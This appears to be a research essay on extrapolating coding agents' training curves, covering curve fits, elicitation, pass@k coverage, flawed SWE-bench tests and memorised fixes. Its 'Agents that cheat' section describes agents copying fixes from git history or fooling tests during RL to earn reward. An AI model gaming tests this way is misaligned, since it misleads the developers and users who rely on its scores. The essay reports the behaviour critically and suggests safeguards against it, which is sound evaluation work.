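The choice of curve affects the estimated ceiling. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 39.0 after two hours, 48.1 after six and 51.3 after 12. A log-sigmoid through those three scores has a ceiling of about 55.4. A Gompertz curve, which rises faster at first and flattens more slowly, has a ceiling of 56.1, and a Weibull curve has one of 53.0. All three curves pass within half a point of the scores at four, eight and ten hours. The estimated room for improvement after 12 hours therefore ranges from 1.7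 to 4.8 points, even though this agent's curve has already begun to flatten.

*EdgeBench* prefers the log-sigmoid because of a theory about how agents make progress. Each task consists of many small parts, and finishing one can make others easier. If *x* is the finished share of the attainable score, the theory says

d*x*/d(ln *t*) = *βx*(1 − *x*)

where *t* is time and *β* plays the role of steepness. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. One experiment supports the idea that agents build on earlier work. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 after working continuously for 12 hours, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. That rules out luck over repeated attempts as the whole explanation, but many other formulas would also reward accumulated work.

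According to the theory, the attainable score rises if a longer run makes new approaches usable, so a ceiling fitted to 12 hours isn't a lasting limit. In the paper's extrapolation test, a fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 with typical errors below one point. Opus 4.8 gained 3.2 points between hours six and 12, so the forecast wasn't trivial, but it covered less than one doubling of time.

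In the same scores, Opus 4.8 gained 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points in successive two-hour periods. If the gains had followed a log-linear trend from the same 6.7, the later ones would have been 3.9, 2.8, 2.2 and 1.8. Most of the slowdown is what any log-linear trend would produce, and only the shortfall from that trend suggests a ceiling. The last 0.4 points may not be worth the price to someone paying by the hour, whether or not there is a ceiling.

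### What a sigmoid fit assumes

Every log-sigmoid has a ceiling, so fitting one always produces a ceiling estimate, even when the data show no sign of a ceiling. If an agent's true trend were perfectly log-linear, random error would bend the measured points slightly downward in about half of its training runs, and the fit would turn that bend into a ceiling. In the other half, the fitted ceiling would tend to rise to whatever maximum the fitting program allowed. Modis (2007) recalls complaining to Cesare Marchetti, a well-known user of S-curves, that anything that grows will fit one, and Marchetti agreed. Modis adds that a straight line also fits the middle of an S-curve.

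A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so some ceiling is certain. People disagree about whether the ceiling is well below 100%, and assuming an S-shaped curve doesn't settle that. Interconnects argues that because accuracy is bounded, ScaleRL's fitted curves are more useful for choosing between training methods than for revealing anything fundamental about models. That use is reasonable because, when the curves for two recipes have both started to flatten, their fitted ceilings can show which recipe is worth training longer, even if both estimates are somewhat off.

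Some checks on these fits are weaker than they seem. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve to models that generate their own training problems, and reports that the fitted ceiling varied by only 1.1% when half of the data points were removed at random. But random removal leaves points near the end of the run, which are the ones that determine the ceiling. Removing data from the end, which the paper also tries, is a much harder test. The paper uses fitted ceilings as an additional way to compare methods and says that the true ceilings are unknowable. Cheng and colleagues give a similar warning about the ceilings they fitted. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes a related problem with scaling laws for loss. When several sets of constants fit equally well, the set returned depends on the fitting program's search method.

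The formula also assumes that the score never falls, which is untrue of many RL runs. In the ScaleRL comparisons, a recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of the model's responses hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10% to 15% of responses were cut off. A team could have predicted the instability by counting unfinished responses, but not by fitting a log-sigmoid to the pass rate.

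## What a rising pass rate shows about capability

A model can understand a bug and still fail the task because it calls a tool wrongly, runs out of turns or writes a correct fix that the tests don't accept. When its pass rate rises during training, it may have learned more about software, or training may have got it to show more of what it already knew, which researchers call elicitation.

Elicitation can raise a score without any training. In February 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that their scores improved significantly, although the models' weights hadn't changed. Developers often leave such settings out when they publish results. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that the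 scores published in one week of September 2026 would make Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Without the prompts, tools and sampling methods behind each score, readers can't tell whether that ranking reflects the models or the setups.

### A rising curve from tool format alone

A pre-trained model has read a lot of code but few transcripts in the exact format a scaffold requires. Suppose an agent needs 30 actions per task, and one malformed command ruins the attempt. Throughout training, the agent understands code well enough to solve 60% of the tasks. The only effect of each doubling of training is to halve the share of its commands that are malformed.

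| Training (relative) | Malformed commands | Attempts with none | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 5% | 21.5% | 12.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 46.8% | 28.1% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 68.6% | 41.1% |
| 16 | 0.63% | 82.9% | 49.7% |

A log-linear fit to these five pass rates has an R-squared of 0.99, even though the agent has learned nothing about debugging. Extrapolating the fit gives a pass rate of 64% after the next doubling, but the actual rate would be 55%, and this training could never raise it above 60%.

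Real agents can often recover from a bad command, so the effect should be weaker in practice. A team could measure the effect by giving every checkpoint the same short round of fine-tuning on agent trajectories before testing. All the checkpoints would then be able to use the tools, and any remaining rise in pass rate would have to come from something else.

### How much mid-training added in daVinci-Dev

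*daVinci-Dev* uses the same successful trajectories to fine-tune models with and without mid-training, so its results include both ends of such a curve. The plotted curves climb to about 50% for the 32B model and 55% for the 72B. When the models at both ends are fine-tuned, the same mid-training run adds only 0.6 points for the 32B (53.0% to 53.6%) and 1.2 points for the 72B (56.6% to 57.8%). Neither gain reaches the roughly 2.2 points needed to rule out chance with four runs per model. Fine-tuning also processed only 3.5 billion tokens (five passes over 0.7 billion), about a thirteenth of the 46.4 billion in the mid-training run.

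Pull requests made up 90% of that run, and they contributed very little once the model had good trajectories. After mid-training on the Python pull requests alone and then fine-tuning, the 72B model scored 56.5%, compared with 56.6% for fine-tuning alone. The 32B model scored 52.9%, compared with 53.0%.

This means that the slope of the curve is a poor guide to how much additional mid-training would improve a fine-tuned agent, which is the kind most teams would release. It doesn't prove that the climb was pure elicitation, because the fine-tuning trajectories came from GLM-4.6, a stronger model, and a student can learn debugging habits from them as well as tool format.

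The best counterargument comes from the team's experiments with a weaker fine-tuning set, SWE-smith, a public collection of about 0.11 billion tokens of trajectories, mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fine-tuning on SWE-smith alone brought the 72B model only to 38.0%. Mid-training on the larger pull-request corpus added 8.4 points at 72B and 4.7 at 32B, gains too large to be chance.

Learning the tool format is unlikely to explain those gains. Pull requests contain no terminal output and no record of an agent searching a repository, though the team did rewrite the Python edits as search-and-replace blocks like those in many scaffolds. The models probably learned something about where fixes go and what they look like. With the stronger trajectories, however, the same corpus added only 1.6 points at 72B and 1.1 at 32B, so models seem to learn most of this from those trajectories too.

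Kimi-Dev, an earlier open 72B coding model, shows the same pattern. Its developers mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on SWE-smith, it scored about 46%, eight points more than the model without mid-training. The daVinci team then fine-tuned the final Kimi-Dev model, which had also been through RL, on the stronger trajectories. It scored 56.2%, compared with 56.6% for the model that had only been fine-tuned.

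Results on tests without a scaffold are some evidence that mid-training taught the models more than tool use. On HumanEval, where each task is to write a single Python function, the 32B model rose from 58.2% to 81.4% and the 72B from 64.3% to 76.7%. Part of this gain may also be elicitation, since a base model can lose points by failing to give its answer in the expected form. The smaller model also ended with a higher score than the larger one, which would be odd if the test mainly measured knowledge. On three science benchmarks, the gains were between 0.4 and 2.1 points.

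### Solving more problems, or the same ones more often

Pass@1 can rise because an agent solves new problems or because it becomes more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Pass@k with a large *k*, often called coverage, helps distinguish the two.

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage before and after RL. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 coding problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers from each version of the model for each of 377 programming-competition problems from CodeContests. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once.

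| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 19.7 | 32.3 | 42.7 | 51.3 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| After RL | 31.6 | 41.7 | 48.4 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 60.5 |

With one attempt, the trained model is far ahead. With 256 or more it is behind.

On one reading, RL mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve, and narrowed the range of problems it could solve. The untrained model needed only four attempts to match what the trained model did in one. Coverage fell from 238 problems to 228. The trained model solved just 12 problems that the untrained model never did. Even if it solved those every time, they would account for only 3.2 points of the 11.9-point rise in pass@1, so most of the gain came from problems that both versions could solve.

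One of the lost problems shows how training can remove a working method. The task is to add up the absolute differences between all pairs of numbers in a list of up to 100,000. Before RL, the model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the sum fast to compute. After RL, all 1,024 programs ran out of time.

RL seems to narrow a model's choice of methods more generally. Cheng and colleagues compared the untrained model with a version trained on mathematics alone, using 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. A language model sorted the answers by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may have been new to the model, or too rare to turn up in 16 tries.

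The other reading is that the trained model is more capable, and that the drop in coverage matters less than it seems. Someone who asks for a program gets one answer, or a few, and can't pick the correct one out of 1,024 without a reliable test. The drop is also uncertain. After training, the model no longer solved 22 problems it had solved before, but it solved 12 new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12% of the time. Some of the gains were substantial. On one problem about switching on lamps, the model went from no correct answers to 74 out of 1,024.

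High coverage can also come from luck. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the untrained model had a pass@1 of 37% but answered every question correctly at least once over repeated attempts. A thousand random guesses per question would produce the same result. Code that passes tests is much harder to guess, so this problem is smaller on CodeContests.

Coverage grew in other experiments, especially where the untrained model rarely succeeded. On BoxNet, a planning task, RL on mathematics and code raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 11.2% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 67%. Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on mathematics only, and its coverage on the same task rose from 16% to 30% while its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. The training data also mattered, since the Qwen model's CodeContests coverage rose only from 238 problems to 240 when it trained on mathematics alone.

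The mathematics results are too small to be conclusive. The mathematics-only version of Qwen lost two questions on the AIME 2024 competition and gained two on AIME 2025, each of which has 30 questions. Three of those four changes depended on between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. Even when a model fails a question all 1,024 times, its true success rate on that question could be as high as 0.29%.

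Cheng and colleagues argue that a change in how often the model picks each method could produce both the gains and the losses, so wider coverage doesn't prove that RL taught new methods. A method that has become too rare to observe may reappear under a different prompt or after more training.

All the agent curves compared earlier plot pass@1, so they can't show which kind of improvement occurred. Measuring pass@16 on SWE-bench Verified would take 8,000 trajectories per checkpoint, which is feasible for the first and last checkpoints. But 16 attempts may be too few to detect a loss of coverage. On CodeContests, coverage still rose at 16 attempts, and the loss appeared only at 256. Measuring pass@256 on SWE-bench Verified would take 128,000 trajectories per checkpoint.

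### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

SWE-bench Verified was meant to remove the flawed tasks in SWE-bench, and in 2025 Epoch AI considered its error rate relatively low, at an estimated 5% to 10%. However, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

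In 49 of the 82 tasks, a fix passes the tests only if it matches details of one particular solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue. A correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

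The effect on a curve depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the share of flawed tasks, *c* the agent's pass rate on sound tasks and *m* its pass rate on flawed ones. The measured pass rate is then

*P* = (1 − *f*)*c* + *fm*

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass them, *m* would be 0 and the highest possible score would be 83.6%. If an agent improved from 90% to 100% on the sound tasks, its benchmark score would rise from 75.2% to 83.6% and then stop. Faulty tests can therefore make a curve level off even when the agent could still improve. OpenAI began its audit because the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

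Well below the 83.6% limit, the same faulty tests make every gain look about a sixth smaller but don't bend the curve. The 72B model in *daVinci-Dev* scored 54.9%, which would correspond to about 66% on sound tasks. Its measured score was nearly 29 points below the limit, so faulty tests give no particular reason to expect its curve to flatten soon. *daVinci-Dev* also repaired a few tasks whose official fix failed the tests, so its scores are not strictly comparable with other reported scores.

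Agents pass some of the flawed tasks, which is also a problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which could only have come from its training data. Anthropic's best models have since scored above 90%, so they must have passed more than 30 of the 82 flawed tasks.

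To see how common such memorization is, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact wording from the issue for at least some tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting scores on it.

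Memorised fixes are less of a problem for the shape of a single learning curve than for a comparison between models. Every checkpoint in a run starts from the same pre-trained model, so any fixes it memorised are present from the beginning. The daVinci team kept the benchmark's repositories out of its own data but couldn't control what was in Qwen2.5's pre-training data. If further training makes memorised fixes easier to use, they would make the curve steeper, but nobody has measured by how much.

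SWE-Bench Pro, the first replacement OpenAI recommended, had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation. If broken tasks were always impossible, no model could score much above 70%, but some have tests so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's AI agents found it in 4.1%. Such tests raise pass rates, and training against them could teach an agent to stop before a fix is complete.

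Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" as part of a series of benchmark audits that Stewart (2026) announced in October in *The Epoch Brief*. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, its checks for leaked answers, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be easy to apply to training curves, because a team that has kept its per-task results can drop the tasks known to be faulty and redraw the curve without running the agent again.

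### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a sound test by copying the human fix instead of writing its own. Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, can store later versions as well as earlier ones, so an agent that searches the repository's history may find the fix there. Epoch AI therefore deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off network access during its tests.

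Cheating is a particular concern in RL, where the program rewards any attempt that passes. If an agent stumbles on a way to copy the fix or fool the tests, the next update makes that behaviour more likely, and the average reward rises just as it would if the agent had got better at debugging. Reading a sample of successful trajectories from several checkpoints would show whether the agent was cheating.

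Cheating can also distort comparisons between models. If one model cheated in 1% of its attempts and another in 10%, a difference of a few points in their pass rates on a poorly guarded benchmark could come from cheating alone.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the patch

A project might still refuse a patch that legitimately passes every test. The patch might repeat code that already exists elsewhere, as the GPT-4 Turbo fix for Requests did, or ignore the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review agents' patches that had passed the automated tests. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which patches to merge, and these four would not have merged many of the ones they reviewed. The changes were small, with the human fixes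 in the sample averaging about 17 lines.

The share of tasks for which an agent produces a mergeable patch is its pass rate multiplied by the share of passing patches that a maintainer would accept. If this acceptance rate stays constant during training, the pass-rate curve has the right shape but is too high. If it changes, the curve can misrepresent progress. For example, if the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while the acceptance rate falls from 60% to 50%, the agent still produces mergeable patches for only 30% of tasks. Training that rewards only test results does not reward the agent for keeping the acceptance rate up. Fine-tuning on careful trajectories might raise the acceptance rate, and the pass rate would then understate the agent's progress.

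Agents also score much lower on private code that they can't have seen in training, though the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified in other ways. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a test built from private codebases licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. In September, the best of eight combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so the standard error could be as large as 15 points, even though the company scored 640 attempts in all.

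## When an unsaturated curve justifies predicting further gains

A team that goes from "the curve hasn't flattened" to "more training will bring more gains" relies on five claims:

1. The pass rate was still rising at the end of training.
2. The rise followed the logarithm of training steps or data.
3. The trend continues beyond the last measurement.
4. The team can go on training in the same way.
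5. A higher pass rate means more of the ability that the forecast is about.

A stronger prediction requires more of these claims to be true. Fu and colleagues predict only that a larger training set would bring additional gains. That could come true without a log-linear trend, but it is a weak prediction, since it would hold even for an agent that could gain only 3.5 more points before reaching its ceiling. A team that predicts three more points from the next doubling needs all five claims. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the forecast has about a 33% chance of being right.

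### Whether the curve was still rising, and in what shape

The published rises are far too large to be chance. Song and colleagues' agent rose from 6.2% to 57.8% on a benchmark with a standard error of about two points. But an agent can improve over a whole run and still have stopped improving by the end, so the relevant evidence is the gain over the last doubling alone. With four benchmark runs per checkpoint and a task-by-task comparison, a team can detect a gain as small as about 2.2 points, so it would usually detect a steady gain of three points per doubling but not a gain of one point.

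The case for a logarithmic shape is weaker, since R-squared can't distinguish a line from a curve that is about to level off. This may not matter for a short extrapolation. The four invented curves that agreed up to 1,000 steps (a line, a power law and two log-sigmoids) predict between 57.5% and 58.4% at 2,000 steps, so a team could pick the wrong one and be off by less than a point. At 4,000 steps, the range widens to between 59.9% and 62.1%.

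Those curves all bend gently, though. When a curve with a sharper bend also fits the data, the forecasts can diverge within one doubling, as they did in two real training runs.

### Two runs extended past the fitted range

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base twice with RL, once on mathematics problems alone and once with coding problems added. Each step used 512 problems, with 16 answers to each. They tested the models on mathematics (MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), programming (LiveCodeBench) and reasoning about plans (ACPBench). They fitted a log-linear trend and a log-sigmoid to the scores up to step 200. Then they continued both runs to step 350, which took the total computing time to nearly twice what the fits had covered.

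The next table gives the R-squared of each fit against training steps, the score at step 200, and the score each fitted curve predicts for step 350. The predictions come from putting the published constants into the two formulas. Scores are percentages.

| Training data | Benchmark | R-squared, line | R-squared, log-sigmoid | Score at step 200 | Line at step 350 | Log-sigmoid at step 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
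| Mathematics | MATH500 | 0.976 | 0.985 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 0.976 | 0.979 | 33.1 | 38.2 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 0.902 | 0.953 | 25.2 | 28.7 | 25.8 |
| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 0.867 | 0.895 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 0.827 | 0.899 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 89.9 |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 46.2 | 54.9 | 45.5 |
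| Mathematics and code | AIME 2025 | 0.990 | 0.983 | 31.4 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.956 | 0.961 | 36.7 | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Mathematics and code | ACPBench | 0.944 | 0.956 | 72.1 | 78.6 | 73.7 |

Both forms fit almost equally well. The log-sigmoid usually has a slightly higher R-squared, but it also has one more adjustable constant. On AIME 2024, two fits to the mixed run have R-squared values of 0.977 and 0.992, yet their forecasts differ by more than nine points when extended by only four-fifths of a doubling in steps.

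The mathematics run then followed the line more closely. The run with added code leveled off, and the line overpredicted its scores by a growing amount. The log-sigmoid came closer than the line to that run's scores on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, and to its five-benchmark average.

The line and the log-sigmoid each predicted one run better, but the mixed run is more informative because their forecasts differed more. For the mathematics run, the five forecasts average 52.2% with the line and 51.9% with the log-sigmoid, so the extra training could do little to distinguish them. For the mixed run, which the log-sigmoid predicted better, the averages are 59.9% and 56.1%.

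The curve that fit better up to step 200 didn't reliably give the better forecast either. When Cheng and colleagues measured training in GPU-hours instead of steps, the line fit the mixed run's ACPBench scores slightly better than the log-sigmoid did (0.934 against 0.926), but the later scores curved away from the line.

The fitted ceilings depended heavily on how training was measured. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the ceiling was 48.5% with training measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with training measured in steps. The model had reached 36.7%, so it had about 12 points left to gain by the first fit and about one by the second. If GPU-hours grew as an exact power of steps, the two fits would have the same ceiling, because the change of units would alter only the midpoint and the steepness. The actual relationship is close to such a power, since answers got gradually longer and each step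 took more time. Either a small departure from it or a fitting search that settled on a different solution moved the ceiling by ten points.

For the mathematics run on the same benchmark, the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value allowed, and the fitted midpoint was about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the fitted run. Cheng and colleagues say such a midpoint is only weakly identified and that longer-range forecasts need separate validation.

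The mathematics benchmarks consistently followed the fitted predictions, while coding and planning were less predictable. Single benchmarks were also less stable than their average, which matters for coding agents because nearly all their published curves show a single benchmark.

The experiment has only one run for each data mixture, and the models answered in one response instead of working through a repository, so it can't show how often an agent's curve will bend. But it directly tests whether a curve that is still rising will keep rising at the same rate, and in one of the two runs that rate did not hold for even one doubling.

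### Forecasts that worked and forecasts that didn't

Some forecasts have extrapolated much further. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of single-function Python tasks. It based the prediction on smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, a gap of about ten doublings (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

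This is the best support for the claim that a trend in coding scores can continue far beyond the data, but the conditions were unusually good. OpenAI compared separate, finished models trained in similar ways, and it forecast performance only on problems that the smaller models sometimes solved. A coding agent's curve on SWE-bench Verified includes the hardest tasks, and whether the curve bends depends on the agent's progress on those.

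The other successful predictions also came under favourable conditions. Khatri and colleagues predicted the level at which an RL run would plateau, but only after the bend in its training curve. Szot and colleagues predicted the results of larger tool-use runs using a scaling law that accounted for the type of data.

Predictions have a worse record across many benchmarks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks that related language models' scores to their pretraining loss. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow the expected formula. On the other 28, scores fell as models got better at predicting text, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

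A clean trend in one laboratory could also vanish in another. Lourie and colleagues took the ten tasks that this study shared with a second one and scored both sets of models against the same reference text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in the other, which had used fewer answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. A coding team that fits a line to less than two doublings can miss a trend for the same reason.

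The 39% describes mostly small models answering short questions, and it counts tasks whether or not anyone had reported a trend for them, so it isn't the chance that a coding agent's trend will continue. Coding teams that publish a log-linear curve have already seen a trend, which makes their odds better. But an agent goes through more stages of training than those models did, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) attributes the mixed results of such forecasts partly to the compounding difficulties of tuning each stage. Lourie and colleagues advise using plots and regression diagnostics to check for a scaling law in one's own setting before relying on it. A coding team has to do the same, since a trend in another group's agent is weak evidence about its own.

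### Whether the same training can continue

Even if the curve would keep its shape, someone has to supply the training that the forecast assumes. The optimistic case is that public code is plentiful and can be turned into tasks automatically. Zeng and colleagues showed that this works, but that most pull requests don't yield usable tasks. Of the 146,568 pull requests they started with, they could install the software for 23,389 and confirm working tests for 10,169. Stronger models then attempted those tasks and produced 8,209 successful trajectories, about one for every 18 of the original pull requests.

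To double the set at that rate, the team would need another 147,000 pull requests. It had prioritized the repositories with the most stars on GitHub, so the new pull requests would come from less popular projects. Because the new data would differ from the original data, the curve measured on the original might not apply to it.

Less popular projects could plausibly be just as instructive, or more so if they add variety. But they are new data, so a team can only test this by training on a sample of them.

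### What happened after the Skywork-SWE curve

In June 2025, Zeng and colleagues reported that their 32B model solved 38.0% of SWE-bench Verified and that they saw no signs of saturation. Within nine months, Song and colleagues had reached 61.4% and Fu and colleagues 62.4% with models of the same size.

Scores did rise a long way, as forecast, but Fu and colleagues used only about 13,000 trajectories, 1.6 times as many as Zeng and colleagues. On the earlier trend of about 14 points per tenfold increase in data, the extra trajectories account for about three of the 24 points between the two models.

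Differences between the teacher models explain some of the remainder. About 60% of the trajectories that Zeng and colleagues collected came from four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Max and two versions of DeepSeek-V3. These models solved 20.0%, 31.4%, 32.4% and 38.8% of the benchmark in the OpenHands scaffold. The student solved 38.0%, already above three of them and just below the fourth. Fu and colleagues used GLM-4.7 as a teacher, which scored 66.2% in an openly available scaffold.

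The choice of tasks also mattered. Fu and colleagues trained the same 32B base model on the same teacher's trajectories for a different set of tasks, SWE-rebench. That model scored 50.2% in SWE-agent, 12.2 points below the one trained on OpenSWE. The SWE-rebench set was probably smaller, since the team had 18,800 tasks from that source and 45,300 of its own, so quantity may explain part of the gap. The gap was only 2.6 points with the 72B model.

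The later models also had longer context limits, more actions per task and more passes over the data, and one of them started from a different version of Qwen2.5. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. Nobody has scaled the 2025 recipe to 20,000 or 80,000 trajectories either, so the original claim that its performance hadn't saturated remains untested.

The curve predicted much less than a 32B model would soon be able to do. At the log-linear rate, reaching 62% would have taken several hundred thousand trajectories.

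### When the wider trend speeds up

Old trends can also fail because progress gets faster. If a company's pretraining loss started to fall much faster than in earlier years, a forecaster who extended the old trend would underestimate the new models.

This wouldn't contradict standard scaling laws, which describe how performance changes as a developer adds computing power to a fixed training method. A company's results over several years also reflect improvements to the method, so they can exceed what the laws predict even if the laws hold for each training run.

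How much ability improves as loss falls is a separate question. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that pretraining loss corresponds closely to capability across changes in model size, architecture and settings, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. A company's pretraining data probably changes over several years of models.

Something like this has happened to test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates one acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, when developers began using more RL and letting models write out long chains of reasoning. One of the four measures it examined, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such a restricted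 setting.

If that is right, the same change in training bent some curves upward but left the WeirdML curve straight. A team looking only at WeirdML would not have known that the other curves were bending.

### Whether the pass rate tracks the right ability

The last claim is fairly safe for a company that sells an agent for fixing Python issues, since the benchmark resembles the product. For broader abilities, the evidence is mixed.

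Training on OpenSWE also raised scores on tests unrelated to repositories. The 32B model improved from 58.0% to 66.2% on MATH-500 and from 18.5% to 23.3% on the science problems in SciBench. Its score on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, stayed at 83.6%. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training improved multi-step reasoning but not recall. Some of the gain may come from drawing out ability the models already had, because they were compared with base models that had no practice in answering questions.

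In the Cheng experiment, some abilities fell while the headline scores rose. The run with mathematics and code raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 46.2%, but lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 66.2% to 56.7% and on a tool-calling test from 30.9% to 20.6%. In one tool-calling transcript from the mathematics run, the task was to request five facts about axolotls. The original model made one correct call. The trained model made the same call, but then generated made-up exchanges with the tool and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

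A forecast based on AIME would have been right about AIME but wrong about tool use. Developers can guard against this with little effort by testing each checkpoint on a few tasks outside the training domain. These tests show when the abilities are diverging, though they don't make the pass rate a better measure.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

No single extrapolation distance is safe for every curve. A practical limit is the point at which forecasts from plausible curves differ by more than is acceptable for the decision. To find it, a team can fit a log-linear trend and a curve with a ceiling, using the same number of constants in each, and report both forecasts. The two forecasts for the invented agent at 1,000 steps stay within a point of each other over the next doubling, but those for the mixed run in the Cheng experiment were already nine points apart on AIME 2024 before the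 next doubling was complete.

The team should also have made correct predictions over the same distance before. Suppose it has eight checkpoints, each at twice the steps of the last, and averages four benchmark runs at each. It fits the line to the first six and predicts the last two. If luck in the attempts is the only source of scatter, the typical residual is about 0.75 points. At a slope of three points per doubling, the line predicts a gain of 3 ± 2.8 points one doubling ahead and 6 ± 3.2 points two doublings ahead.

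A test at the nearer checkpoint can barely distinguish a continuing trend from a complete stop. A test at the further checkpoint, two doublings out, can distinguish them, but it would often miss a slowdown to half the old rate. With only one benchmark run per checkpoint, the margins of error double and even the further test becomes inconclusive. The full set of tests takes 16,000 trajectories, which is a lot for a small team but costs little compared with training for two more doublings because of a bad forecast.

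Passing this test supports a forecast of about two more doublings if three other conditions hold. The points should come from finished runs, or from runs whose learning rate doesn't produce the late rise. The new data should come from the same source as the old, or the team should have trained on a sample of it first. The scaffold and its limits should stay the same. A forecast across a tenfold increase in training, such as from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, needs held-out points that cover more than three doublings. None of the coding-agent papers behind the "no saturation" claims describes such a test.

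A weaker forecast requires less evidence. If the last doubling clearly helped and the data for the next one is already available, it's reasonable to expect at least part of that doubling to help too. Most curves with a ceiling flatten over several doublings, so an abrupt stop would be unusual unless training became unstable or the data ran out.

### A developer deciding whether to pay for more training

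The weak forecast is often enough for a developer deciding whether to keep training. The invented agent from earlier is at 55% after 1,000 steps. If a step costs $20 and a percentage point is worth $10,000, another 1,000 steps cost $20,000. They add three points, worth $30,000, if the line continues, or about 2.7 points, worth $27,000, if the agent is on the log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 70%. Both gains exceed the cost, so the developer can justify the extra training without knowing which curve is right.

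If the only alternative to the trend continuing is that gains stop completely, the purchase pays off on average when the trend has more than a two-thirds chance of continuing. The next doubling costs $40,000 and still adds only about three points, so it loses money even if the trend stays perfectly log-linear.

The developer can also buy the extra training in stages, testing the agent after the first 500 steps and stopping if it hasn't improved. The expected gain by then is under two points, so noise could hide it in a single comparison. But if the forecast is wrong, the developer has paid only for the tests and the extra training done so far.

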